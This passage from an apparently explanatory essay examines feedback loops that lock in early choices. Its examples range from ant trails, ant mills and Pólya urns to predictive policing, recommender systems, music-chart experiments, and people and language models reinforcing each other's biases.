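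In the first version of the model, only returning ants lay scent and only outbound ants follow it. Returning ants choose a branch by its length, not its scent, so their marks are close to independent data. Manoj and Prasath prove that this colony never gets trapped. It divides evenly between equal branches, whatever its size, and always favours the shorter of two unequal ones.

In the second version, ants lay and follow scent in both directions, as Argentine ants do. An outbound ant marks its branch before it has found anything, and the mark influences the next ant's choice. When outbound ants mark at more than about 0.9 times the rate of returning ants, the even split becomes unstable and the colony commits to one branch, which then carries up to 80 per cent of the traffic.

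That figure is close to the measured 80 per cent because Manoj and Prasath chose the colony size in the model to produce it. With other sizes, the maximum ranged from about 75 to 92 per cent. The trap in the model is also much weaker than the real one, in which ants stayed on a branch that was 100 per cent longer than the other. At the settings they plot, a colony can stay on the longer branch only if that branch is at most 1.5 per cent longer. At 5 per cent, the model has only one steady state, and the colony ends up on the short branch.

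The model therefore reproduces the kind of trap that Goss and colleagues observed, but not its size. This may be because the real colonies were not permanently stuck. Perna and colleagues put the scent's half-life between 30 minutes and four hours, and Goss and colleagues waited no more than 30 minutes after opening the shortcut. A colony that needed one scent lifetime to switch could have looked trapped throughout that wait. Or real ants may respond more strongly to an old trail than the simulated ants do. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

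In the bridge models, the ants reach the food. Manoj and Prasath also describe a state, which they call camping, in which most ants don't reach the food even though it is still there. If the reward for being near other ants is too large, an outbound ant does best by staying where the trail is most crowded. In their example, this happens when the colony becomes nine times larger, because more returning ants make the trail itself more rewarding.

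### The ant mill

Trail following can fail more completely in army ants, which are blind or nearly so and march in columns guided by scent. A group that loses the main column sometimes walks in a circle, called an ant mill, until the ants die of exhaustion. In *Edge of the Jungle* (1921), the American naturalist William Beebe described a mill 370 metres around, which took each ant two and a half hours to circle. In 1944, the animal psychologist Theodore Schneirla published an account of another mill, which he discussed as a problem of trail following and orientation. He called it "a unique case" in his title, so mills of that kind can't have been a familiar sight. Researchers have since reproduced mills in laboratories and computer simulations.

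A mill can form while every ant behaves normally. It starts when a disturbance separates a group from the main trail. The ants at the front have no scent to follow, so they wander, while those behind follow them and strengthen their track. If the leading ants happen to curve round far enough to meet the group's own track, they follow it as they would the main trail, because it is the strongest scent in the area. The column then has no front, because each ant has another ahead of it. Every lap adds more scent to the circle and makes it more attractive than the unmarked ground on either side.

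Erhard, Franco and Reis (2019), in *The Directed Edge Reinforced Random Walk*, turned this into a theorem about a single ant on a network of points and connecting paths. For each path, they count how often the ant has crossed it in one direction and subtract the crossings in the other direction. At each point, the ant picks its next path with a probability proportional to

e^(s × net crossings in that direction)

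where s is any positive number and measures the strength of the reinforcement. (Erhard and colleagues write it β, but it is not the loop gain.) The theorem states that on any finite, connected network that contains at least one loop, the ant will with probability one end up going round a single circuit forever. Mathematicians call a connected network without loops a tree, and trees are the only finite exception. The result also holds on an infinite square grid. It does not require strong reinforcement, since any s above zero is enough.

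To see why, suppose the ant is walking round a ring with one side path, and s = 1. When it returns to the junction after one lap, the way ahead has a net count of 1, the side path 0 and the way back −2. The ant has a 71 per cent chance of continuing round the ring. This rises to 88 per cent after two laps, 95 after three and over 99 after five. The chance of leaving shrinks by a factor of almost three with each lap, so quickly that the ant has about a 57 per cent chance of never leaving at that junction, if we ignore the small risk that it turns back elsewhere on the ring.

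If the ant leaves the circuit, it wanders until it starts another. Erhard and colleagues prove that after every escape, the chance of being trapped for good is at least some fixed positive number δ. The chance of escaping n times in a row is therefore at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. To establish δ, they consider an ant that always takes the path with the highest net count. Because the network is finite, the ant must eventually return to a point it has already visited, which completes a circuit.

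This proof depends on the pull of the ring growing exponentially. If the pull grew only in proportion to the number of laps, the chance of leaving at the junction would fall roughly as one over that number. Such chances add up without limit, so the ant would eventually leave. Erhard and colleagues leave open what happens in general when the pull grows as a power of the net count, and what a group of ants would do. More ants reinforce a circuit faster, but ants that meet it from the other side can cancel its marks.

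Real army ants can't walk forever and their scent fades, so the theorem doesn't show how common mills are among them. It proves that an animal can end up circling by following its own marks, without an obstacle or a mistake in applying the rule. The double bridge also contains a loop, but Argentine ants don't circle it endlessly. They turn round at the food and at the nest, and a return trip along a branch strengthens the trail instead of cancelling it.

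### Two traps compared

A colony on the long branch still gets food, and ants returning from the food renew the trail. If the food ran out, fewer ants would return and the trail would weaken. The record therefore contains some information about results, but, as with route B, it is missing for the short branch, which hardly any ants have used since it opened.

Ants in a mill pass neither food nor nest, so no result enters the loop to strengthen or weaken the trail. In Hardt's formula for the recorded average, the strength of the stable signal, α, would be zero. Every lap produces the same evidence, the ants' own passing, so more data cannot help. Among the trained models, Adam and colleagues' simulation with full trust comes closest, but its patients without alarms still contribute real outcomes.

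An outsider would also notice the two traps in different ways. A colony on the long branch looks healthy because traffic is busy and food is coming in, so only someone who knows about the other branch would see the loss. In a mill, traffic is just as busy but no food arrives. Clicks correspond to traffic, so a company that judged its recommender by clicks alone could not tell the two traps apart.

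### Where the comparison with trained models holds

In both ants and trained models, early choices influence later ones, and the influence can grow faster than the evidence behind it. The bridge experiments isolate this effect. The order in which the branches opened determined which one most colonies of Argentine ants used, even though the ants had no false information. Likewise, an app with an accurate map could end up recommending the slower of two roads if that road had opened first.

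The comparison is weaker on who makes the mark. An ant lays its own scent, and the next ant can detect how strong the scent is but not why it is there. Marks left by ants that followed the trail mix with those of ants that found the branch by themselves. A driver leaves a trace only if the company records one, and the company decides what goes into it. Engineers can later separate drivers who followed the app's advice from those who ignored it, but only if the company recorded the route the app recommended before each trip as well as the trip itself.

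Ants in the bridge models also have fewer ways to escape a bad trail than real ants do. Real ants make random errors at forks, some remember routes, and some species can mark a path as unrewarding. Drivers have even more information, such as road signs or a neighbour's opinion, although an ant that has walked both branches may know more than a driver who has seen only one recommendation. Exhaustion eventually ends an ant mill, whereas retraining can repeat the same error for as long as the company runs the system.

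The largest difference is that engineers can change the rules. No ant in the colony can see both branches from above, lower n or decide that scent should evaporate faster. Computer scientists who borrowed the ants' method for finding short routes have made such changes many times. The review *Ant colony optimization* lists nine successful versions of the algorithm from 1991 to 2001. But engineers who can intervene may not know that they need to. Goss and colleagues built the second branch, so they knew it was shorter. A navigation company can know whether route B is faster only if somebody has timed it.

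## When only the chosen option leaves a record

Suppose the navigation app picks a road for each driver at random, in proportion to the trips it has logged on each road so far, and every driver follows the advice. A driver on A adds a trip to A's count and nothing to B's. Mathematicians have studied this process, called the Pólya urn, for about a century. Even without a faulty map or any other initial error, A's share of the logged trips can end up almost anywhere between zero and 100 percent.

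### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability two thirds. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Two blacks are just as likely, so the chance of one of each is also one third. The pattern continues, so after 100 draws every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A fair coin almost never lands heads fewer than 30 times in 100 tosses, but the urn gives fewer than 30 reds in about 30 per cent of runs.

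Red's share settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. The first added ball moves the share from 50 per cent to 67 or 33, and the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. After 100 draws, the share typically moves by only about five more points, however long the drawing goes on. An observer would see a stable figure, say 73 per cent, and might take it for a property of the balls, even though a second urn with the same start could settle at 20 per cent.

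In this urn, a colour with 60 per cent of the balls gets 60 per cent of the draws. Other urns respond more or less strongly. If p is red's share, they draw red with probability

G(p) = pⁿ / [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ]

which is Deneubourg's choice function for ants with k set to zero. When red has 60 per cent of the balls, its chance of coming up next is 55 per cent if n is one half, 60 per cent if n is 1 and 69 per cent if n is 2.

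Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2021), in *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths*, state that if G is a smooth function, red's share of such an urn converges to a fixed point, a value where G(p) = p, at which the slope of G is at most 1. Red's share tends to rise where G(p) is above p, because the draws contain more red than the urn does, and tends to fall where G(p) is below p. The share can settle at a fixed point only if it tends to return there from both sides, which it doesn't when the slope is above 1.

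With n = 2, the fixed points are 0, one half and 1. The slope at one half is 2, so any small lead grows and one colour takes over, sometimes early. If the urn holds ten red balls and one black, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will ever draw black again. With n = 1, somebody is certain to draw it again eventually. With n = one half, the draws push the share back toward one half, and the colours even out. The ordinary Pólya urn, where n = 1, is the borderline case, in which every share is a fixed point and nothing corrects the effect of the early draws.

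### Competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives railway gauges as an example. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

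In a simple version of Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each new user makes a technology more attractive to everyone. Suppose a lead of ten users is enough to outweigh a buyer's own preference. Until one technology leads by ten, everyone buys their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random with each arrival. If A reaches a lead of ten first, buyers who prefer B choose A as well, and B never sells again. On average, one technology reaches that lead after only about a hundred buyers.

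Mathematicians call such a limit an absorbing barrier, because the count cannot leave it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the barriers would be reflecting if technologies became less attractive as more people used them. A technology with a large lead would then lose its next buyers to its rival, and the market would stay divided.

Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. An earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, argues that small events, unlike coin tosses, don't always average out over time and can determine market shares.

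Arthur's buyers have good reason to follow the majority, because a technology is more useful to them when many others use it. Even with a better record, a buyer would not choose an incompatible railway gauge. In the trip-counting app, by contrast, route A takes 25 minutes however many people drive it, so its popularity is no reason to prefer it. Crime records are like the trip counts in this respect.

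### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crimes will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Some incidents are recorded because residents call the police, and others because an officer on patrol was there to see them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one officer and two districts, A and B, each with its own colour. The colour of a ball drawn each morning determines which district the officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of that district's colour is added to the urn. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at exactly the district's true rate, which is generous to the police. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of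 crime.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, this is a Pólya urn that skips the days without a find. The long-run split depends only on the starting numbers and luck. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two districts with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal and each find added one ball, the first district would keep about 62 per cent of the patrols for good, give or take three points, and the record would never show that the rates were equal.

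If the rates differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of days in A and on 11 per cent of days in B. When patrols are evenly split, B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new balls, so it gets more patrols, which then find more crime there. B's share of new balls is larger than its share of patrols at every split except 0 and 100 per cent. By the fixed-point rule, all patrols end up in B with probability one, although B has only 10 per cent more crime.

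The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and with such similar rates it takes an extremely long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share reaches 60 per cent only after about 14,000 finds. One officer who finds a crime every nine or ten days would need well over three centuries to make that many. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and early luck matter much more than the one-point difference, and they may favour the district with less crime.

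Larger differences have faster effects. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of the forecasting program PredPol against drug crime in Oakland. Ensign and colleagues built on that study, taking the two districts with the most recorded incidents and a randomly chosen one, which had only seven. Daily drug use, estimated from public health data, was 3.69 incidents in the first district, 2.82 in the second and 2.36 in the random one. The first district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random district but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use.

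If patrols were allocated in proportion to drug use, the first district would get 57 per cent of them when paired with the second and 61 per cent when paired with the random one. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the first district's share instead moved toward 100 per cent. Each ball in the urn had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, which kept the number of balls low enough for new finds to change the mix quickly, but Ensign and colleagues report similar results without this decay.

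Another simulation used PredPol's own forecasting model, in which each recorded incident raises the predicted crime rate in its district for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Over 300 simulated years, the model retrained every day on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the predicted rates for the two districts set the odds of a patrol going to each. The predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

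These simulations show what the rule does under given assumptions, but they can't establish what happened in a real city. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could a program that learned from biased records once and was never retrained.

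### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report crimes in a district where no officer is patrolling, so their calls put a floor under its record. Let w be the weight of the reports in the data and 1 − w the weight of the officer's finds. If reports also follow the true crime rates, which we can write a and b, then A's share of patrols x settles where it equals A's share of new records:

x = a[w + (1 − w)x] / {a[w + (1 − w)x] + b[w + (1 − w)(1 − x)]}

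The table applies this to two districts, A and B. B has twice as much crime as A, so it should get 67 per cent of the patrols.

| Weight of residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 67% |

Even a small share of reports prevents a complete takeover and removes the influence of the starting counts. Kious and colleagues mention the underlying result that an urn converges to one predictable split if drawing any colour can lead, directly or indirectly, to more balls of every other colour. But the split is correct only if the police ignore the crimes they discover themselves or the districts have equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues note that forecasts are most useful when rates differ, which is also when the distortion is largest.

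The reports help only to the extent that they are independent data. Ensign and colleagues call it a strong assumption that patrols don't influence what residents report, and cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one district rarely call the police, the reports consistently pull the split toward a wrong value.

### Discarding finds from heavily patrolled districts

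Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model with one change. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and record the find only if that ball has the other district's colour. The more often patrols go to a district, the less likely each find there is to be recorded.

Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The police make 90 finds in A and 10 in B. They keep a tenth of the finds in A and nine tenths of those in B, which leaves 9 from each district and correctly shows equal crime. In general, if A gets a share x of the patrols and the true crime rates are a and b, the number of finds kept is proportional to x × a × (1 − x) in A and (1 − x) × b × x in B. Because both contain the factor x(1 − x), the kept finds reflect the true rates whatever the current split of patrols.

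In the simulations, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the right shares. The filter also worked on PredPol, whose predictions then fluctuated noisily around the correct split. Police can use the filter without seeing how the program works, because it changes only the input data. Instead of discarding finds, they could keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, a method known as propensity weighting.

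For data that include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the officer's finds and give more weight to reports from the district without a patrol that day. The reweighting seems unnecessary, because filtered finds and unweighted reports are each proportional to the true rates, and so is their sum. If finds and reports have equal weight, the reweighting would move the first Oakland pair from its target of 57 per cent to about 55.

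In the example with 1,000 patrols, the filter discards 82 of 100 finds. When patrols are very lopsided, most of the remaining information comes from a few visits to the neglected district, so the estimates are noisy. If patrols never go there, no data remain to correct. The filter also restores only the rate at which officers find crime, so if they search people more aggressively in A, the corrected record will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if finds and reports stop tracking the true rates.

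### Recommenders with many users

A recommender chooses among thousands of items for many people at once, so a popular item can crowd out alternatives that would suit some users better. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and added ten new items at every step. Each user had fixed tastes and knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them before choosing it. Users still favoured items near the top of the list, and an item in tenth place carried only 16 per cent of the weight it would have had in first.

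Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that was given every user's tastes. In one set of runs, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, and watched for another 50. In the other, they started training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen.

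When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained recommenders also started earlier and ran for longer. Still, users' tastes never changed in these simulations, so the growing similarity must have come from what the recommenders put at the top.

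The loop also affects tests of a replacement. Engineers usually check a new recommender against recorded choices that it hasn't seen, but the old recommender influenced those choices. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour algorithms similar to the old one. A much better system could fail because the record contains few of the items it would have recommended.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let the user's interests change too. Their system shows a simulated user five items at a time from a pool of 100. The more the user likes an item, the more likely they are to click on it. For some items, each click raises the user's interest a little and each showing without a click lowers it, so interest in them tends to drift toward an extreme. Jiang and colleagues call a system degenerate if the user's interests move away from where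 they started without limit.

They compared five ways of choosing the items over 5,000 steps. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. A system given the user's exact interests at every step narrowed them faster than two standard learning algorithms that had to estimate them from clicks. Accurate predictions did not prevent this narrowing, because the accurate system kept showing whatever the user already liked most.

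Adding some randomness to the accurate system made the drift worse at first, because the random choices turned up items that the user could become even more attached to. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items worked better for some systems. With five new items at every step, the drift stopped under Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses items according to how likely they are to be the best, but continued in the systems with perfect knowledge, which kept choosing the same items.

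These results depend on the assumed rule for how clicks change interest. Under that rule, the user never tires of certain items, and interest in one item never affects interest in another. The study is more useful for comparing recommenders than for predicting how far a real person's tastes would narrow.

Tests of remedies rarely follow the loop for long enough to reveal such effects. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies evaluated their methods on fixed data without updating the model. For their own review, they screened 347 papers for remedies tested over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Only 24 papers qualified, 22 of them about recommenders. Among the 24, 54 per cent measured only performance, such as the share of recommendations that users clicked on, and 17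 per cent measured only fairness. A remedy may raise clicks by reinforcing the loop, so performance figures alone are weak evidence that it corrected an error.

### The inverted music chart

Real people can notice that a popular song is bad. *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on this in which 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants did not see other people's choices, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others each belonged to one of eight separate groups, called worlds, and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

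The worlds produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. The chart therefore affected downloads mainly by changing which songs people heard. A song could have few downloads because listeners didn't like it or because few people, if any, had heard it, and the download count didn't show which.

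Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts then tested whether a false chart could become true. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports the experiment. They let two worlds run normally for a while, then inverted the chart. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw the false counts plus any new downloads.

For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, and the inverted worlds had fewer downloads overall. But the very best songs recovered. The top song started in last place on a list that people had to scroll through, yet among the second half of the participants it drew level with the song that replaced it in one world (75 downloads to 74) and was well ahead in the other (99 to 58).

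A much better option can thus recover from a very bad start, as long as people can still find it. Few participants reached the bottom of the list, but those who heard the best song there downloaded it often enough to move it up. Songs of middling quality had no such advantage over their neighbours, so a false lead among them could last much longer. Similarly, in the urn with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the small difference has little effect for a very long time.

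van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that even the remaining errors were on their way out. The argument uses what is in effect the fixed-point rule. An inferior option stays ahead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the inversion had put the worse song ahead, and in all 20 its share of new downloads was smaller than the share shown on the false chart. But the experiment ended before the process was complete, so the data can't rule out that some pairs would have stuck partway.

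In the 2006 experiment, the rankings also moved closer to quality over time. van de Rijt compared each world's ranking with the quality ranking, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. When the songs appeared in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about what it would have been if people had chosen on quality alone. When the site sorted songs by popularity, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, and choices based on quality alone would have given 0.75. The sorted list slowed the correction, presumably because fewer people heard the songs near the bottom.

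To see how the process ends, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between two options in each of seven questions, on subjects from wallpaper to elections. Among people who couldn't see others' choices, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option. The main group saw false counts that initially gave the less popular option a 93 per cent share. In all seven questions, the better option eventually won a majority.

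A smaller group of about 550 people saw only options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the new participant had no choice, and the computer recorded that option for them. In this group, the inferior option locked in for two of the seven questions.

The arithmetic shows why it was only two. Let p be the inferior option's past share and q the probability that people choose it when they see both. Its chance of getting the next choice is

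p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers participants who see only the inferior option, and the second covers those who see both. For any p between 0 and 1, the total exceeds p exactly when q is above one half. In the two questions that locked in, 54 and 55 per cent of participants who saw both options picked the inferior one, compared with 40 and 31 per cent of people who saw no counts. In the other five questions, fewer than half of those who saw both did so, and the better option should eventually recover. Recovery is slow, however, because with q at 40 per cent and a past share of 93 per cent, the inferior option still gets 91.7 per cent of new choices.

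Restricted exposure made the false lead persist, and the popularity counts made it permanent when enough of the people who could see both options followed them.

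## When the users' own judgement moves toward the model

The loops described so far could still be corrected because some people kept their own opinions. A few drivers took route B against the app's advice, and listeners who found the best song at the bottom of an inverted chart downloaded it anyway. If such people learn from the system, they can adopt its mistake, and their choices then stop correcting it.

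Suppose the navigation app estimates 32 minutes for route B, while drivers correctly believe that it takes 20. The app asks drivers for their estimates, and each new version sets its own halfway between its previous estimate and the drivers' current belief. If the drivers never change their minds, the error halves with each version and approaches zero. Now suppose the drivers also move a tenth of the way toward the app's estimate each time. After one round, the app's estimate is 26 minutes and the drivers' is 21.2. Both eventually settle at 22. Comparing the app with its users can't reveal the remaining two-minute error, because they agree. In Hardt's terms, the stable signal has moved, and moving it back takes new evidence, such as timed trips.

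### Picking up a bias from an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people learn an AI's bias, in several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main task, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people called 53 per cent of the sets more sad, and this bias was largest at the start, before they had practised.

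The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad. The same network showed almost no bias when they trained it on correct answers. It amplified the bias in people's judgements because those judgements were noisy. People were right only 63 per cent of the time, and when many labels are guesses, a model can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. A network trained on random labels, 53 per cent of them "sad", classified every set as sad. When the labels were accurate and 53 per cent were "sad", the bias stayed at 3 per cent.

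A new group of 50 people did 150 trials alone and then 300 with the biased network. In each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33 per cent of disagreements. More importantly, they learned the bias and applied it by themselves. The share of "sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer on that trial, rose from 50 per cent when they worked alone to 56 per cent with the network, and reached 61 per cent in the last of six blocks.

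Three more groups saw answers from the network or from other people, and two of these groups saw the answers with a false label. The effect size d is the average shift divided by the spread of the scores.

| Source of the answers | Label | Shift toward "sad" | Effect size (d) | Switched in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 0.84 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 0.49 | 17% |
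| People | AI | 2.5 points | 0.29 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 0.10 | 11% |

The shift in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance. The partners in the first and last rows weren't equally biased, since the human partners called only 55 per cent of sets sad, which left less bias to learn from them. The two middle rows help separate the effect of the label from that of the content of the answers. The label had the larger effect on whether people gave way immediately, while both affected how much bias they learned over time.

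In another task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their errors. Among another 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, the shift averaged 5 points and grew from block to block. The first group rated the accurate algorithm as more influential, although both algorithms had changed their answers by the same amount. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a system has influenced them.

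Just looking at AI-generated pictures also changed people's judgement. When the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32 per cent of trials before seeing such pictures and in 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

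Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the judgements of the people it had biased, so they observed bias passing from people to the model and then to other people, but not back into the model. They also did not test whether the learned bias lasts after people stop interacting with the AI.

Other studies disagree about how strongly a model pulls its users' judgement. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly. It argues that biases compound with each generation of models, but the hiring experiments tested only the model's effect on people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people repeatedly worked with an AI, and found that their reported beliefs often didn't change at all, although coarse or rounded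 answers may have hidden small shifts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two were strongly correlated (0.87), presumably because the models had learned from human writing. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters had been copying the models, the correlation should have stayed high, though it may have fallen because the later questions were different. The study concludes that models inherit human errors and may then make them harder to correct, because forecasters have less reason to reconsider a mistaken view when a model confirms it.

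### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how a group can become certain of something false. Suppose a language model and 100 users estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement, averages it with their earlier ones, and combines that average with the model's current belief. The model then combines the users' beliefs into its next one. Each belief is weighted by the evidence that seems to lie behind it, multiplied by a trust level. A trust level of 1 counts the other side's evidence in full, and a level of 0.1 counts it at a tenth.

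The user and the model each wrongly treat the other's belief as independent evidence. The model's belief already includes the user's earlier measurements, so a user who adds it to their own counts those measurements twice. The model then learns from the inflated result and passes it on to all its users.

Whether this echo fades depends on the model's trust in each user, λ₁, and each user's trust in the model, λ₂. If every user has evidence worth one measurement, the model's belief appears to rest on 100 × λ₁ measurements, and each user takes back λ₂ times that amount. With both trust levels at 0.12, one measurement comes back as 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. After ten such exchanges it has grown to 38, although nobody has measured anything new. With both at 0.08, it comes back as 0.64 and the echo dies out. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs fail to converge on the truth, with probability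 one, when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For N = 101, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. The printed theorem refers to the users' private averages, which always approach the truth, but its proof concerns their combined beliefs.

Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh it. Solving the equations for trust levels of 0.12 shows that a measurement ends up counting only 69 per cent as much as one made two rounds earlier. If only the users measure, then even after a thousand rounds the group's final belief is about as accurate as an average of eleven rounds of measurements.

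This error can be small. Eleven rounds with 100 users give 1,100 measurements, and if their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The group can come close to the truth even though the theorem shows that it cannot reach it. The harm is greater if the early measurements share a mistake or if the model starts with a wrong belief. Above the threshold, the model's starting belief keeps a fixed share of the total weight forever, while the group becomes increasingly certain.

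The threshold may also be harder to cross than it seems for a model with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the model gave each of the 100 users a trust level of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the model more than themselves. For a personal model with a single user, N − 1 is 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. The equations also leave out fact-checking and whatever a model learns from sources other than its users.

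### A hundred simulated users and a year of real ones

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using text, with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit forum on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority. The same model played the authority and based its view on the agents' opinions. Another model rated every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9.

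The instructions made this outcome more likely by telling the agents that the authority had expertise and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. No agent received new evidence, and the topics were largely matters of opinion. The simulation therefore shows that agents converge under strong deference, but it can't show that a group of people would settle on a falsehood despite evidence against it.

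Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of topics and subtopics, and measured diversity by the distance between two randomly chosen concepts in the tree. Their main measure used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when the site switches to a model trained on newer human data.

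Results for the first prediction were mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, where it also rose on two of the other five measures. It may have risen because users were discovering new uses for the models. Diversity also tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise with use among light users, though people who found the chatbot unhelpful may have left.

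The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. The data covered three switches to a new version, and the main measure turned down significantly at all three. At one switch, though, four of the six measures showed no significant drop. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures declined after the switches, but only two declined significantly.

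Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch is evidence that the switch caused it. But a switch replaces the whole model. The new version may be better at some tasks, refuse others or write in a different style, and any of these could change what people ask about. The hypothesis is specifically that the bend came from training on beliefs the previous version had influenced, and the dates can't separate that from the other changes. With only three dates, the bends could also have coincided with other events. Less diversity doesn't necessarily mean more error either, since a population also becomes less diverse when it learns a fact.

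Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To isolate the loop's effect, a company could randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether their training included recent user data.

### When users choose the next model's training data

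People also influence a model by choosing among its outputs. Users of an image generator keep the pictures they like best, and these may become training data. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when the users' taste also changes. In their setup, users tend to pick outputs that suit their taste, the next version of the model trains on those picks, and the users' taste then moves a little toward that version's average output.

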